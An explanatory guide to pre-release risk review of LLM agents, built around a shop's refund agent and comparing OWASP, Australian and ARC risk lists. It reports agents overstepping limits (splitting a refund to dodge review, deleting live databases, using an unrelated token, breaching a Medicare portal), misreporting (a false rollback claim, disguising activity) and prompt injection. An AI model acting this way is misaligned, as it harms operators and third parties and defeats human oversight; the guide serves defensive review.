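# Risk categories to evaluate before releasing an LLM agent

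## What does a pre-release review of an LLM agent examine?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal by calling tools, which are other software that can search a database, send an email or move money. Before a company releases an agent to customers, a team should review it to determine what it could do wrong, how likely and how bad each failure would be, and whether the company can accept the risk that remains with its safeguards in place.

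An online shop, for example, might want to automate its support inbox with an LLM agent. The agent would read customers' emails, look up orders in a database of all customers, issue refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval, send emails, and open suppliers' web pages to check things like whether a spare part is in stock.

### One refund, step by step

The model is only one part of this agent. The shop also writes instructions that describe the agent's job and what it must not do, and supplies the tools and the data sources behind them. It may add a memory, which is stored text that carries over from one conversation to the next. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and what it may use them on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also counts controls and logging among the core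 components.

All of this is combined in the context window, the text the model receives at one step. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her $45 back.

1. The shop's software puts the instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email into the context window and sends the lot to the model.
2. The model produces a tool call. This is a structured request, here the name of the order-lookup tool plus an order number.
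3. The shop's software runs the query and adds the order record to the context window.
4. With the record in the context, the model produces a second call, to the refund tool, for $45. The payment software pays, and its confirmation goes into the context window too.
5. A third call sends the customer an email. After that the model produces text with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

The shop's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can make to another. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents the same cycle for its models.

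Ordinary code can check every request before anything happens, which is the most useful fact about this arrangement for a reviewer. If the payment software rejects all refunds above $200, no email can get a $300 refund through it, however clever the email is. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits enforced by code. The exception is that some tools, including web search and page fetching, can run on the model provider's own servers. Anthropic notes that such a tool has usually finished by the time the customer's software sees the call, so a shop that opens supplier pages this way usually can't check those requests before they run.

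### Why a chatbot's review is not enough

Testing a model as a chatbot does not cover all the risks it poses as an agent. A chatbot's bad answer is only text, which a person can ignore, but the shop's agent acts on the model's output by making payments and sending mail. It also reads text from strangers all day, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which text makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. And it has access rights that the people writing to it lack. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

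A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation often fails to refuse it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models anyone can download) on matched requests, once as plain chat and twice with tools available. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and a program checked each tool call for forbidden features such as an empty approval field. The worst performer, Qwen3-14B, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on roughly 150 of those once it had tools under ordinary prompting. The best, Command R 7B, did so for only 10% of the requests it had refused. That figure makes it look safer than it was, because it called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

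In this comparison, the versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions did not, so some unknown part of the gap may come from wording. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It tested six leading models of February 2026 on requests that named a tool and on requests that only described the goal. For five of the six, the phrasing made no significant difference to how often the model attempted a forbidden call.

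They also counted runs in which the model attempted the forbidden call but declined the request in its final message. A reviewer who read only the final messages would mark these runs as safe. Even with explicit safety instructions, there were 219 of them, about 5% of some 4,500 runs. The harm depends on the tool. Looking up another customer's address without revealing it may harm nobody, but if the agent issues a refund and then writes that it cannot issue refunds, the money has still been paid out.

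Neither set of rates predicts how often ordinary shoppers would trigger harmful behavior, because the researchers wrote the requests to be harmful and worded many of them to get past refusals. But the results do show that a reviewer shouldn't approve an agent based on its chat transcripts alone.

### Who can write to it, what it can read, what it can change

Before testing anything, the reviewer can draw the agent's boundaries on paper. For the shop this takes a few minutes and is slightly alarming.

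Anyone who knows the support address can put text into the agent's context window. Every supplier whose pages the agent opens can do the same, and so can anyone who breaks into a supplier's website. If the order form has a box for delivery notes, customers can also write into the database records.

The agent can read every customer's orders, although each email normally concerns only one customer. It can issue refunds of up to $200 each, so fifty refunds could cost the shop $10,000 unless another limit stops them. It can also email anyone in the shop's name.

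Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this sort of map into a test. It lists three properties an agent can have: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should at least be supervised, for instance by a person who approves its actions. The shop's agent has all three and pays refunds unsupervised, so its current design fails the test.

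Government security agencies are stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent access to a database of all customers does not seem to fit that description. IMDA is more permissive, asking the company to limit the agent's reach and then judge whether the residual risk is tolerable. The shop could partly meet all of these recommendations by having the lookup tool return only the orders of the customer who wrote in.

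### Likelihood, severity and reversibility

Risk combines how likely a bad event is with how severe it would be. When the only harm is lost money, multiplying the two works well enough. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month and the agent wrongly refunds $45 for one in every thousand. That costs $450 a month. Now suppose that once in ten years the agent emails a large batch of order histories to a stranger, and the cleanup costs $54,000. Spread over 120 months, that is also $450 a month.

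Hardly anyone would treat the two as equal. The shop can absorb the wrong refunds and perhaps recover a few, while it cannot recall the order histories, and the people harmed are customers who had no say in the matter. So a reviewer also records whether the shop can undo the event and how many people it touches. For the five abilities, a first pass might look like this:

| Ability | A bad outcome | Can the shop undo it? | Who bears it |
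|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails | The agent acts on a false or hostile message | Depends on the action that follows | The shop or its customers |
| Look up orders | The agent retrieves the wrong person's record | Yes, if the record goes no further | One customer, or all of them |
| Issue refunds | The money goes to the wrong person | Sometimes, with effort | Mostly the shop |
| Send emails | The message contains private data or a false promise | No | The recipient, and anyone the email describes |
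| Open supplier pages | False or hostile text enters the context window | Depends on the action that follows | The shop or its customers |

An agent's errors differ quite sharply in how easily they can be reversed. For its *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran its browser-using agent Operator, without safeguards, on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. It found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then had the agent ask for confirmation before consequential steps, which by its estimate cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The error rate comes from an early 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones, but a review can still sort errors by reversibility.

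Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. That figure is weak evidence that a shop's agent will rarely take irreversible actions, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is routine, and Claude did the classifying. The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which was one of the three calls in the kettle case.

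Likelihood also depends on circumstances. IMDA says it rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own steps, the complexity of the task and contact with outside systems. IMDA lists contact with outside systems as a factor in severity too, because the same connection can let hostile text in and private data out. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, so one trial of the kettle refund without problems is poor evidence about the next thousand.

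IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company, that shows how such scores can feed into a design. Dayos rated every type of internal IT request by severity, by reversibility and by whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, on its own, with audits every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. People handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

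### Error, attack and misuse

An agent can issue the same wrong refund for different reasons. It may misread an order number, or refund someone who only asked when the parcel would arrive. An outsider may plant text on a supplier's page that steers the agent into paying. Or a customer may lie about the product. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether they came from the model, the website or the user. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate smartphone apps, similarly distinguishes between deliberate misuse by the user, manipulation by content in the agent's surroundings, and risky operations by the agent.

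Sorting the risks matters because an average error rate predicts some of them better than others. The error rate on a sample of ordinary emails is a fair guide to next month's errors, provided next month's emails resemble the sample. But an attacker looks for the one message in ten thousand that works and then sends it again, so the shop can learn very little about attacks from the average. When a dishonest customer makes a false claim, the agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still pay out, in which case the shop needs to fix its refund policy rather than the model.

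The categories are harder to separate in a support inbox than they were for Operator, whose user was the person it worked for. The shop's agent works for the shop, but its users are members of the public. A customer who hides commands to the model inside a complaint is both a user and an attacker. A workable rule is to count a message as an attack if it tries to override the shop's instructions, and as misuse if it asks for something within the agent's normal job under false pretences.

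### Who does the reviewing

The reviewer usually works for a company that builds on another company's model. IMDA describes a supply chain in which model developers, platform providers, tool providers, agent builders and deployers can all be separate. The shop both builds and deploys its agent. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove a tool, narrow a permission, add an approval step or switch to a different model, but it cannot change how the developer trained the model it uses.

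A customer deploying an agent cannot leave the review to the model's developer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that even a well-trained model can fail through an overly permissive tool, and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. Anthropic is also badly placed to check for them, because it reports that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a single agent's session and cannot see whether a person later reviews the result.

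The shop can affect an agent's safety through its instructions and the software around it. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a short safety paragraph to the instructions, the share of runs with no forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also tested software that blocked forbidden calls and stripped personal data from tool results. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often, but private data reached their replies less often, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model.

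## Which lists of agent risks exist, and do they agree?

Security organizations and governments publish lists of what can go wrong with agents, so a team doesn't have to think up every possible failure itself. Four of these lists suit a review like the shop's. They mostly agree about the dangers but group them very differently. One publisher compared its list's ranking with recorded incidents and found a large mismatch for two entries.

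### Where the four lists come from

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes "Top 10" lists of security risks for developers, two of which concern AI. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which took more than a year of work by over 100 researchers, companies and user organizations. A board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it. Most of its entries describe attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal or abusing its privileges.

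The other is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. This list treats the model as one component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's close summary of the document, reports that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other. The shop needs both because its agent takes actions and contains a model that can leak text.

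Anyone using the OWASP list should also check which edition they have. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a walkthrough on a Taiwanese technology site, Eric (2026) found that OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest more than a week after the newer one was released.

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies instead sorted agent risks into five unranked categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs. Design and configuration risks come from how people set up the system, such as checking permissions only at start-up instead of at every request. Behavior risks include harmful shortcuts, as when an agent whose goal is to keep a server running turns off its security updates. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside software, which can spread one component's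 error to the rest. Accountability risks concern whether anyone can establish afterwards what happened and who is responsible. The agencies illustrate these categories with hypothetical scenarios, which show how failures could unfold but not how often they happen.

The fourth entry is a procedure for making a list of risks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. A team first writes down the elements of its agent, which can be components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), design choices (how agents connect, who has access to what, and what the system logs) or capabilities (what the agent can do on its own). For each element, the team asks whether harm could come from the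 agent failing by itself, an outsider manipulating it, or a tool or resource malfunctioning. Finally, the team names the resulting hazard, such as a data breach.

The framework has 20 elements and three ways to fail, so there are 60 combinations to consider before anyone gets to hazards. Many of them are nonsense. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a "tool malfunction" of the instructions. But the procedure works rather well on the shop, whose agent has several of the framework's capabilities:

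- It conducts business transactions. If the agent fails by itself, it refunds the wrong person.
- It has internet access. If an outsider manipulates it through a supplier's page, it may follow the outsider's commands.
- It manages data. If the lookup tool doesn't verify who is asking, one customer gets another's records.

To keep the register short, the framework suggests retaining only risks supported by academic research or industry cases. This makes sense for a large organization with hundreds of systems to govern, but it excludes failures that nobody has published yet. A small team with one agent can reasonably keep a few unproven entries.

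### How the entries line up

The table sorts the entries of all four lists into six families of risk. Many entries could go in more than one row, so each appears where a reviewer would probably look for it first. ARC provides a way to derive risks instead of listing them, so the table gives the elements, failures or hazards that lead to each family.

| Risk family | OWASP agentic list | OWASP LLM list, with 2026 rank | Six agencies | ARC Framework |
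|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage without an attacker | Rogue agents; human-agent trust exploitation | Excessive agency (3); misinformation (7) | Behavior | Agent failure, in any capability |
| Hostile text that takes control | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning; unexpected code execution | Prompt injection (1); improper output handling (10) | Behavior | External manipulation, especially through internet access |
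| Exposure of private data | No entry of its own | Sensitive information disclosure (2); hidden context exposure (8); vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | No category of its own | Data hazards |
| Wrong or borrowed permissions | Identity and privilege abuse | Part of excessive agency | Privilege; design and configuration; accountability | Roles and access controls; monitoring and traceability |
| Misuse by users | Part of tool misuse and exploitation | No entry of its own | Part of behavior | Illegal activities |
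| Outside components, linked agents and spending | Supply chain vulnerabilities; insecure communication between agents; cascading failures | Supply chain (4); data and model poisoning (5); unbounded consumption (6) | Structural | Tool or resource malfunction; agent architecture; delegation |

OWASP's agentic list has no separate entry for leaks of private data or runaway costs, although a hijacked agent can cause both. Its LLM list covers these risks but has no entry for agents that pass messages to one another. A team that used only one list would miss some risks.

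The agencies' five categories are broad enough to cover almost any failure, which is a weakness for testing. "Behavior", for example, includes both an agent that misreads a request and one that an attacker has taken over, and these need different tests.

ARC includes hazards that security lists tend to neglect, such as discriminatory decisions. Suppose the shop's agent approves refunds more readily for customers who write fluent English. This risk has an obvious place in an ARC register but not in either OWASP list. Deriving risks this way doesn't rank them, though, so the team still has to decide which of its thirty or so plausible entries to test first.

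The customer who lies about a cracked kettle doesn't fit neatly into any of the four lists. ARC comes closest because its category for illegal activities mentions fraud, but it describes agents that take part in crimes, and the shop's agent is being fooled. Such lies may well be the most common way for a shop to lose money, and a team that works only from published lists could overlook them.

### What OWASP did with 7,714 incidents

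Earlier editions of the LLM list were based entirely on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's co-chair Steve Wilson, reports that the leaders built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. About one in seven records (1,075) lacked enough detail to sort and were left out, leaving 6,639.

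The incidents then counted for 25% of the ranking and the practitioners' votes for 75%. The leaders kept the incidents' share low so that one noisy year of data wouldn't overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They considered 25% enough to move an entry by a tier where votes and incidents differed widely.

Practitioners aren't neutral either. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, which sells security products (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*). That doesn't show which way a vote would lean, but people who work on a threat every day, or sell protection from it, might be expected to rate it highly.

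Unbounded consumption, the risk that someone, or a loop in the agent itself, runs up enormous computing costs, rose the most in the new order, from tenth to sixth. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Improper output handling, where software passes on a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to last, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more cases. A rank only compares an entry with the other nine, so the fall doesn't make the problem less serious for a team that already has it.

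Votes and incidents agreed on the ranking of excessive agency. In the press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the entry on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputed the ranking, telling ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. This objection might matter for an agent that maintains software, but it has little force for one that answers emails about kettles, which does no repairs and has no use for access to every customer's orders.

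### Prompt injection: first in the vote, missing from the incidents

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk for the third year in a row, though it wouldn't have made the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the low count reflects defensive effort, and the danger is as great as the voters think.

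The weights by themselves don't obviously put injection first. Injection ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti says that votes and incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If both put it second, its average is 2, and it should have taken first place. OWASP could still get its published order by averaging scores instead of ranks, provided injection won the vote by a wide margin. But Invicti gives the defense explanation as the main reason that injection kept the top spot, while ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank. If Invicti is right, injection's rank depends partly on that explanation instead of the data, so it matters whether the explanation is sound.

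This explanation has some merit. A company can limit what its agent can access, so that a successful injection changes the model's output but harms nobody, and no one would report that as an incident. But security teams also try hard to prevent data leaks, and disclosure still ranks high in the incident record. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the defenses that keep the incident count low must be mostly outside the model, and companies with weak permissions should be having many incidents.

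Perhaps they are, but the databases don't contain them. A vulnerability database records flaws in software that other people use and need to patch. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes an OWASP survey of 53 agent projects, 28 of which were coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by the coding agent Claude Code with 22, and both products have many outside users. If a hidden command on a supplier's page made the shop's private agent pay out $200, there would be no product to patch and probably no advisory. The shop might not notice, because the payment would look like any other refund.

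Classification could matter even more. If planted text made an agent send private records to a stranger in 100 incidents, sorting them by cause would give 100 prompt injections, while sorting them by result would give 100 disclosures and no injections. OWASP's diagram of the ten risks, as Eric describes it, arranges them in rings, with ways into the system on the outside, things that make an attack worse in the middle, and final harms at the center. One incident can involve all three. If the classifiers gave each record a single label, they may well have chosen the final harm, since that is what people notice and write down. Some records may also omit the cause, and some injections may be among the 1,075 cases that had too little detail to sort.

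A separate OWASP report on agent incidents, published in June 2026, gives this explanation some support. Help Net Security identifies prompt injection as the technique that connects most of the incidents, and OWASP maps it to six of the ten entries on the agentic list. Yet injection barely appears in another document that the same project published within about two months of this one. The two documents used different collections of incidents, so the contrast isn't proof, but it's what one would expect if injection is often classified under its consequences.

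Incident counts also don't reflect severity. A false delivery date and a leaked customer database each count as one incident, whereas a voter may rank a rare but severe risk above a common but minor one.

These explanations can be tested because they make different predictions. Researchers could reread a few hundred of the 6,639 records and note the cause and the result separately. If injection's share rises sharply, classification explains much of why it was low. Companies' private incident records would reveal reporting bias, and their logs would show many blocked attempts if defenses were strong. Until someone runs these tests, classification and reporting seem to explain the low share at least as well as defense does, and all three probably contribute.

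Under either explanation, the low count of injections is weak evidence about the shop's own risk. If other companies' safeguards keep the count low, an agent that doesn't have those safeguards yet could face a higher risk. If the databases miss or relabel most injections, the count is a poor measure of the risk to any agent.

### Misinformation: low in the vote, high in the incidents

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident record. According to Invicti, this is the widest gap on the list. Misinformation moved from ninth place to seventh, which is roughly what the weights would produce. If it had ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident record, its weighted average would be 7.25.

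According to OWASP, practitioners still picture a chatbot, but in an agent a false statement can trigger a tool call. If the shop's model wrongly concludes that a kettle is still under warranty, the agent's next step is to make a payment.

The danger is real, but the incident count could exaggerate it for some of the same reasons that it understates injection. The category is very wide. Infosecurity Magazine summarizes it as any incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent, so nearly every mistake a model makes could qualify. False statements are also easy to see, since the person misled can often point to the exact sentence, whereas hidden text on a web page may leave no trace that a victim would recognize. OWASP also included a database of AI harms, where false statements are likely to be common.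 The count also doesn't measure how many false statements led an agent to do anything.

The vote's ranking of wrong answers is probably too low as well. Security specialists are used to looking for an adversary, and many would consider a wrong answer a quality problem for someone else to handle. That division makes little sense for the shop, which loses the same $45 whether an attacker caused the refund or the model misread an order number. The right ranking is likely somewhere between the two, and for agents that can spend money, it is likely closer to the one based on incidents.

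### Using the lists for one particular agent

A ranked list averages over many systems, most of them unlike the one under review. The shop does better to start with its own agent, derive risks from what the agent can do, as in ARC, and then check both OWASP lists for anything it missed. For each entry, the reviewer can write one sentence on how it would happen in this agent, or why it can't.

The order changes quickly once someone does this. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect systems that search documents by numerical similarity of meaning. The shop looks up orders by number, so it can cross that entry out until someone adds a searchable archive of old emails. Prompt injection stays at the top because any stranger can write to the agent, which can both read private data and send messages out. Misinformation belongs well above seventh place because a wrong conclusion can lead directly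 to a refund. The order would be different for an agent that only drafts sales summaries for managers from the company's own figures. Almost no outside text reaches that agent and it can't send anything, so injection drops far down and misinformation may come first.

The reviewer should also ask which safeguards address several entries at once. Eric reviewed OWASP's recommended measures and found that six of the ten entries mainly require limiting permissions, checking authorization in ordinary software, and checking the model's output before other software uses it. Supply chain attacks and poisoned data require checks on where components and data came from. Unbounded consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires fact-checking. Limiting permissions alone would help with most of the list but do almost nothing to prevent wrong answers.

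Public incident records can help a team estimate how likely a risk is, if it looks for agents like its own. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index of more than 7,000 entries, maps each entry to both OWASP lists and lets readers filter the results. If a search for support agents turns up several wrongful refunds, the team has good reason to test for them, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety because many incidents never reach a public database.

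After a limited trial, the shop's own logs will be a better guide than any of these lists. They will be most useful if staff record the cause of each failure, the agent's action and the resulting harm in separate fields, so that an injection that ends in a leaked address counts as both an injection and a leak.

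## What damage can an agent do when nobody attacks it?

Many of the failures in the shop's logs will involve no attacker. Some will be errors, where the agent acts on a misreading or a false conclusion, like the refund to a customer who only asked when her parcel would arrive. In others the agent will overreach, doing something outside its task because that helps finish the task.

Overreach can look like good service. Suppose the shop owes a customer $260 for a coffee machine, but it has set its payment software to reject any refund above $200 so that a person will review it. The agent pays $200 and then another $60. It has read everything correctly and the customer has the right amount, but the agent has bypassed the review. A model that reads more accurately will make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily overreach less, since a more capable model can also find more ways around an obstacle.

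### Excessive agency

Both kinds of failure do more damage when the agent has more power than its task needs. OWASP calls this excessive agency and gives three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without a check. People create all three when they build the agent, so a reviewer can find them in its configuration before testing.

The shop's refund tool probably relies on a payment company's API. Such an API typically offers many operations besides refunds, such as charging a card or changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. If a developer connects the whole API because that is quicker, the agent has all of these functions when it needs only refunds.

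Permissions determine what that one function can act on. The kettle complaint requires a single refund on one order, for no more than the customer paid. If the tool can refund any order the shop has taken, and the model swaps two digits of the order number, a stranger gets the $45. If the tool were permitted only the refund the complaint requires, the payment software would reject the request because the order belongs to someone else.

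The third cause is that the agent can pay out up to $200 without anyone reviewing it. The shop chose that limit, and the job doesn't require it. If most refunds are under $60, a $60 limit would still let the agent handle most of them alone.

Fixing one cause doesn't remove the need to fix the others. An agent with a single function and a narrow permission can still refund a customer who only asked about her parcel, because the order is hers and the permission covers it. Only a check on the decision itself would catch the mistake.

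### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a user's description in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with it, then declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody, including the agent, should change anything. By SaaStr's own account, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It eventually deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

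The agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. SaaStr writes that it "panicked", but only the sequence of events was observable. The model may have mistakenly treated the database as already broken and acted directly on that error.

The agent could do this because the app used the same database for development and for live data. SaaStr admits that the team had never considered that the two might share a database. The freeze was only text given to the model, and SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce it at the time.

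Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database, but he recovered the data anyway (Fortune, 2025). Replit documentation quoted by The Stack describes a rollback that covered database changes, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" (TechTarget). Missing documentation seems a simpler explanation for the false statement than the attempted concealment SaaStr describes, because a model that lacks the facts can give a confident wrong answer without trying to hide anything. Either way, a more trusting user might have given up on data that was still there.

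Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's documentation, publishing an app on its current infrastructure automatically creates a separate live database if the development database contains data, but users with an older type of database have to turn this on themselves. Existing customers should therefore check whether their databases are separated.

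### PocketOS, April 2026

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data, so his article alone is not a reliable source for how the incident ended.

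The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It had no credential for that, so it searched and found an API token (a string of characters that works like a password) in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single request, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

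He had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data, and that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes that every token had full powers. Narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account, and Railway concedes that its interface didn't make the choice of token type obvious.

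Both could be mostly right. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens for a company's own scripts, which are limited in where they work, for instance to one project or environment. Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. The shop's equivalent would be a refund credential that works only for this shop but can also close its payment account.

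Railway had a safeguard that would have made the mistake harmless, but it only covered deletions through the website. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted there, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway had built the API for scripts that do exactly what a programmer wrote, but the agent used it based on a guess. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

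The two companies also described the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both were deleted, and he restored the service from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab said that Railway also stored disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway recovered everything. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both say the data is back.

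The outage still did damage, because people arrived on Saturday morning to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. A reviewer should therefore ask how long a restore takes, as well as whether the shop can restore its data.

Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, and the log of tool calls is better evidence. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, and that explanation may not match what caused the earlier action. The Replit agent also confessed at length, and it was wrong about the rollback.

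That log suggests the agent failed in both ways. It made an error about the target when it deleted the wrong volume. It also overreached when it looked for a credential in an unrelated file and used it for a purpose nobody had approved, which would have been overreach even if the volume had contained only test data.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a clearer case of overreach. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence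 that any of the 19 actions led to real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one unsanctioned action occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The 21% is not very useful as a rate, though, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages and accounts in public places, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one agent.

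AISI had designed the exercise to test the limits of what the models could do, so it deliberately gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the task's setup led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people because it had seen no need to, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when a general security alert flagged it. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

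These conditions explain much of the agent's behavior, but not all of it. In some runs, the agent went outside the exercise even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve it as intended.

It isn't clear whether the model distinguished real people from parts of the exercise. Passages from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suggest that the agent picked the software project by mistake, thinking it was connected with the task. The worst sequence in the incident may therefore have started with an error about the target, as the PocketOS deletion did. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. This doesn't settle whether it thought the person was real, because a model could do the same to a character it thought was fictional.

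### What it implies for commercial agents

Specialists disagree about how much to read into the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who equipped them and put them in a permissive environment. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several developers have taken unauthorized routes that looked useful, even though the developers have enormous commercial reasons to prevent it.

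A breach in Australia a month earlier partly tests Mitchell's view, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. OpenAI researchers had assigned it to work on public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On June 19 the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

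This case counts against the idea that agents overreach only when their task is an attack. But the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case doesn't show that a commercial agent would do the same. It also doesn't show how often such breaches happen. OpenAI's security team found this one in a review of billions of test and training runs, and nobody knows how many similar cases such a review would miss. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Without the number of tasks that went well, that count doesn't show how common such incidents are either.

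AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and that the configurations it used are not for sale. The shop's agent can also do far less, because it can't write and run programs and has no tool for opening accounts on other websites. But it can email anyone in the shop's name, which is enough to mislead real people.

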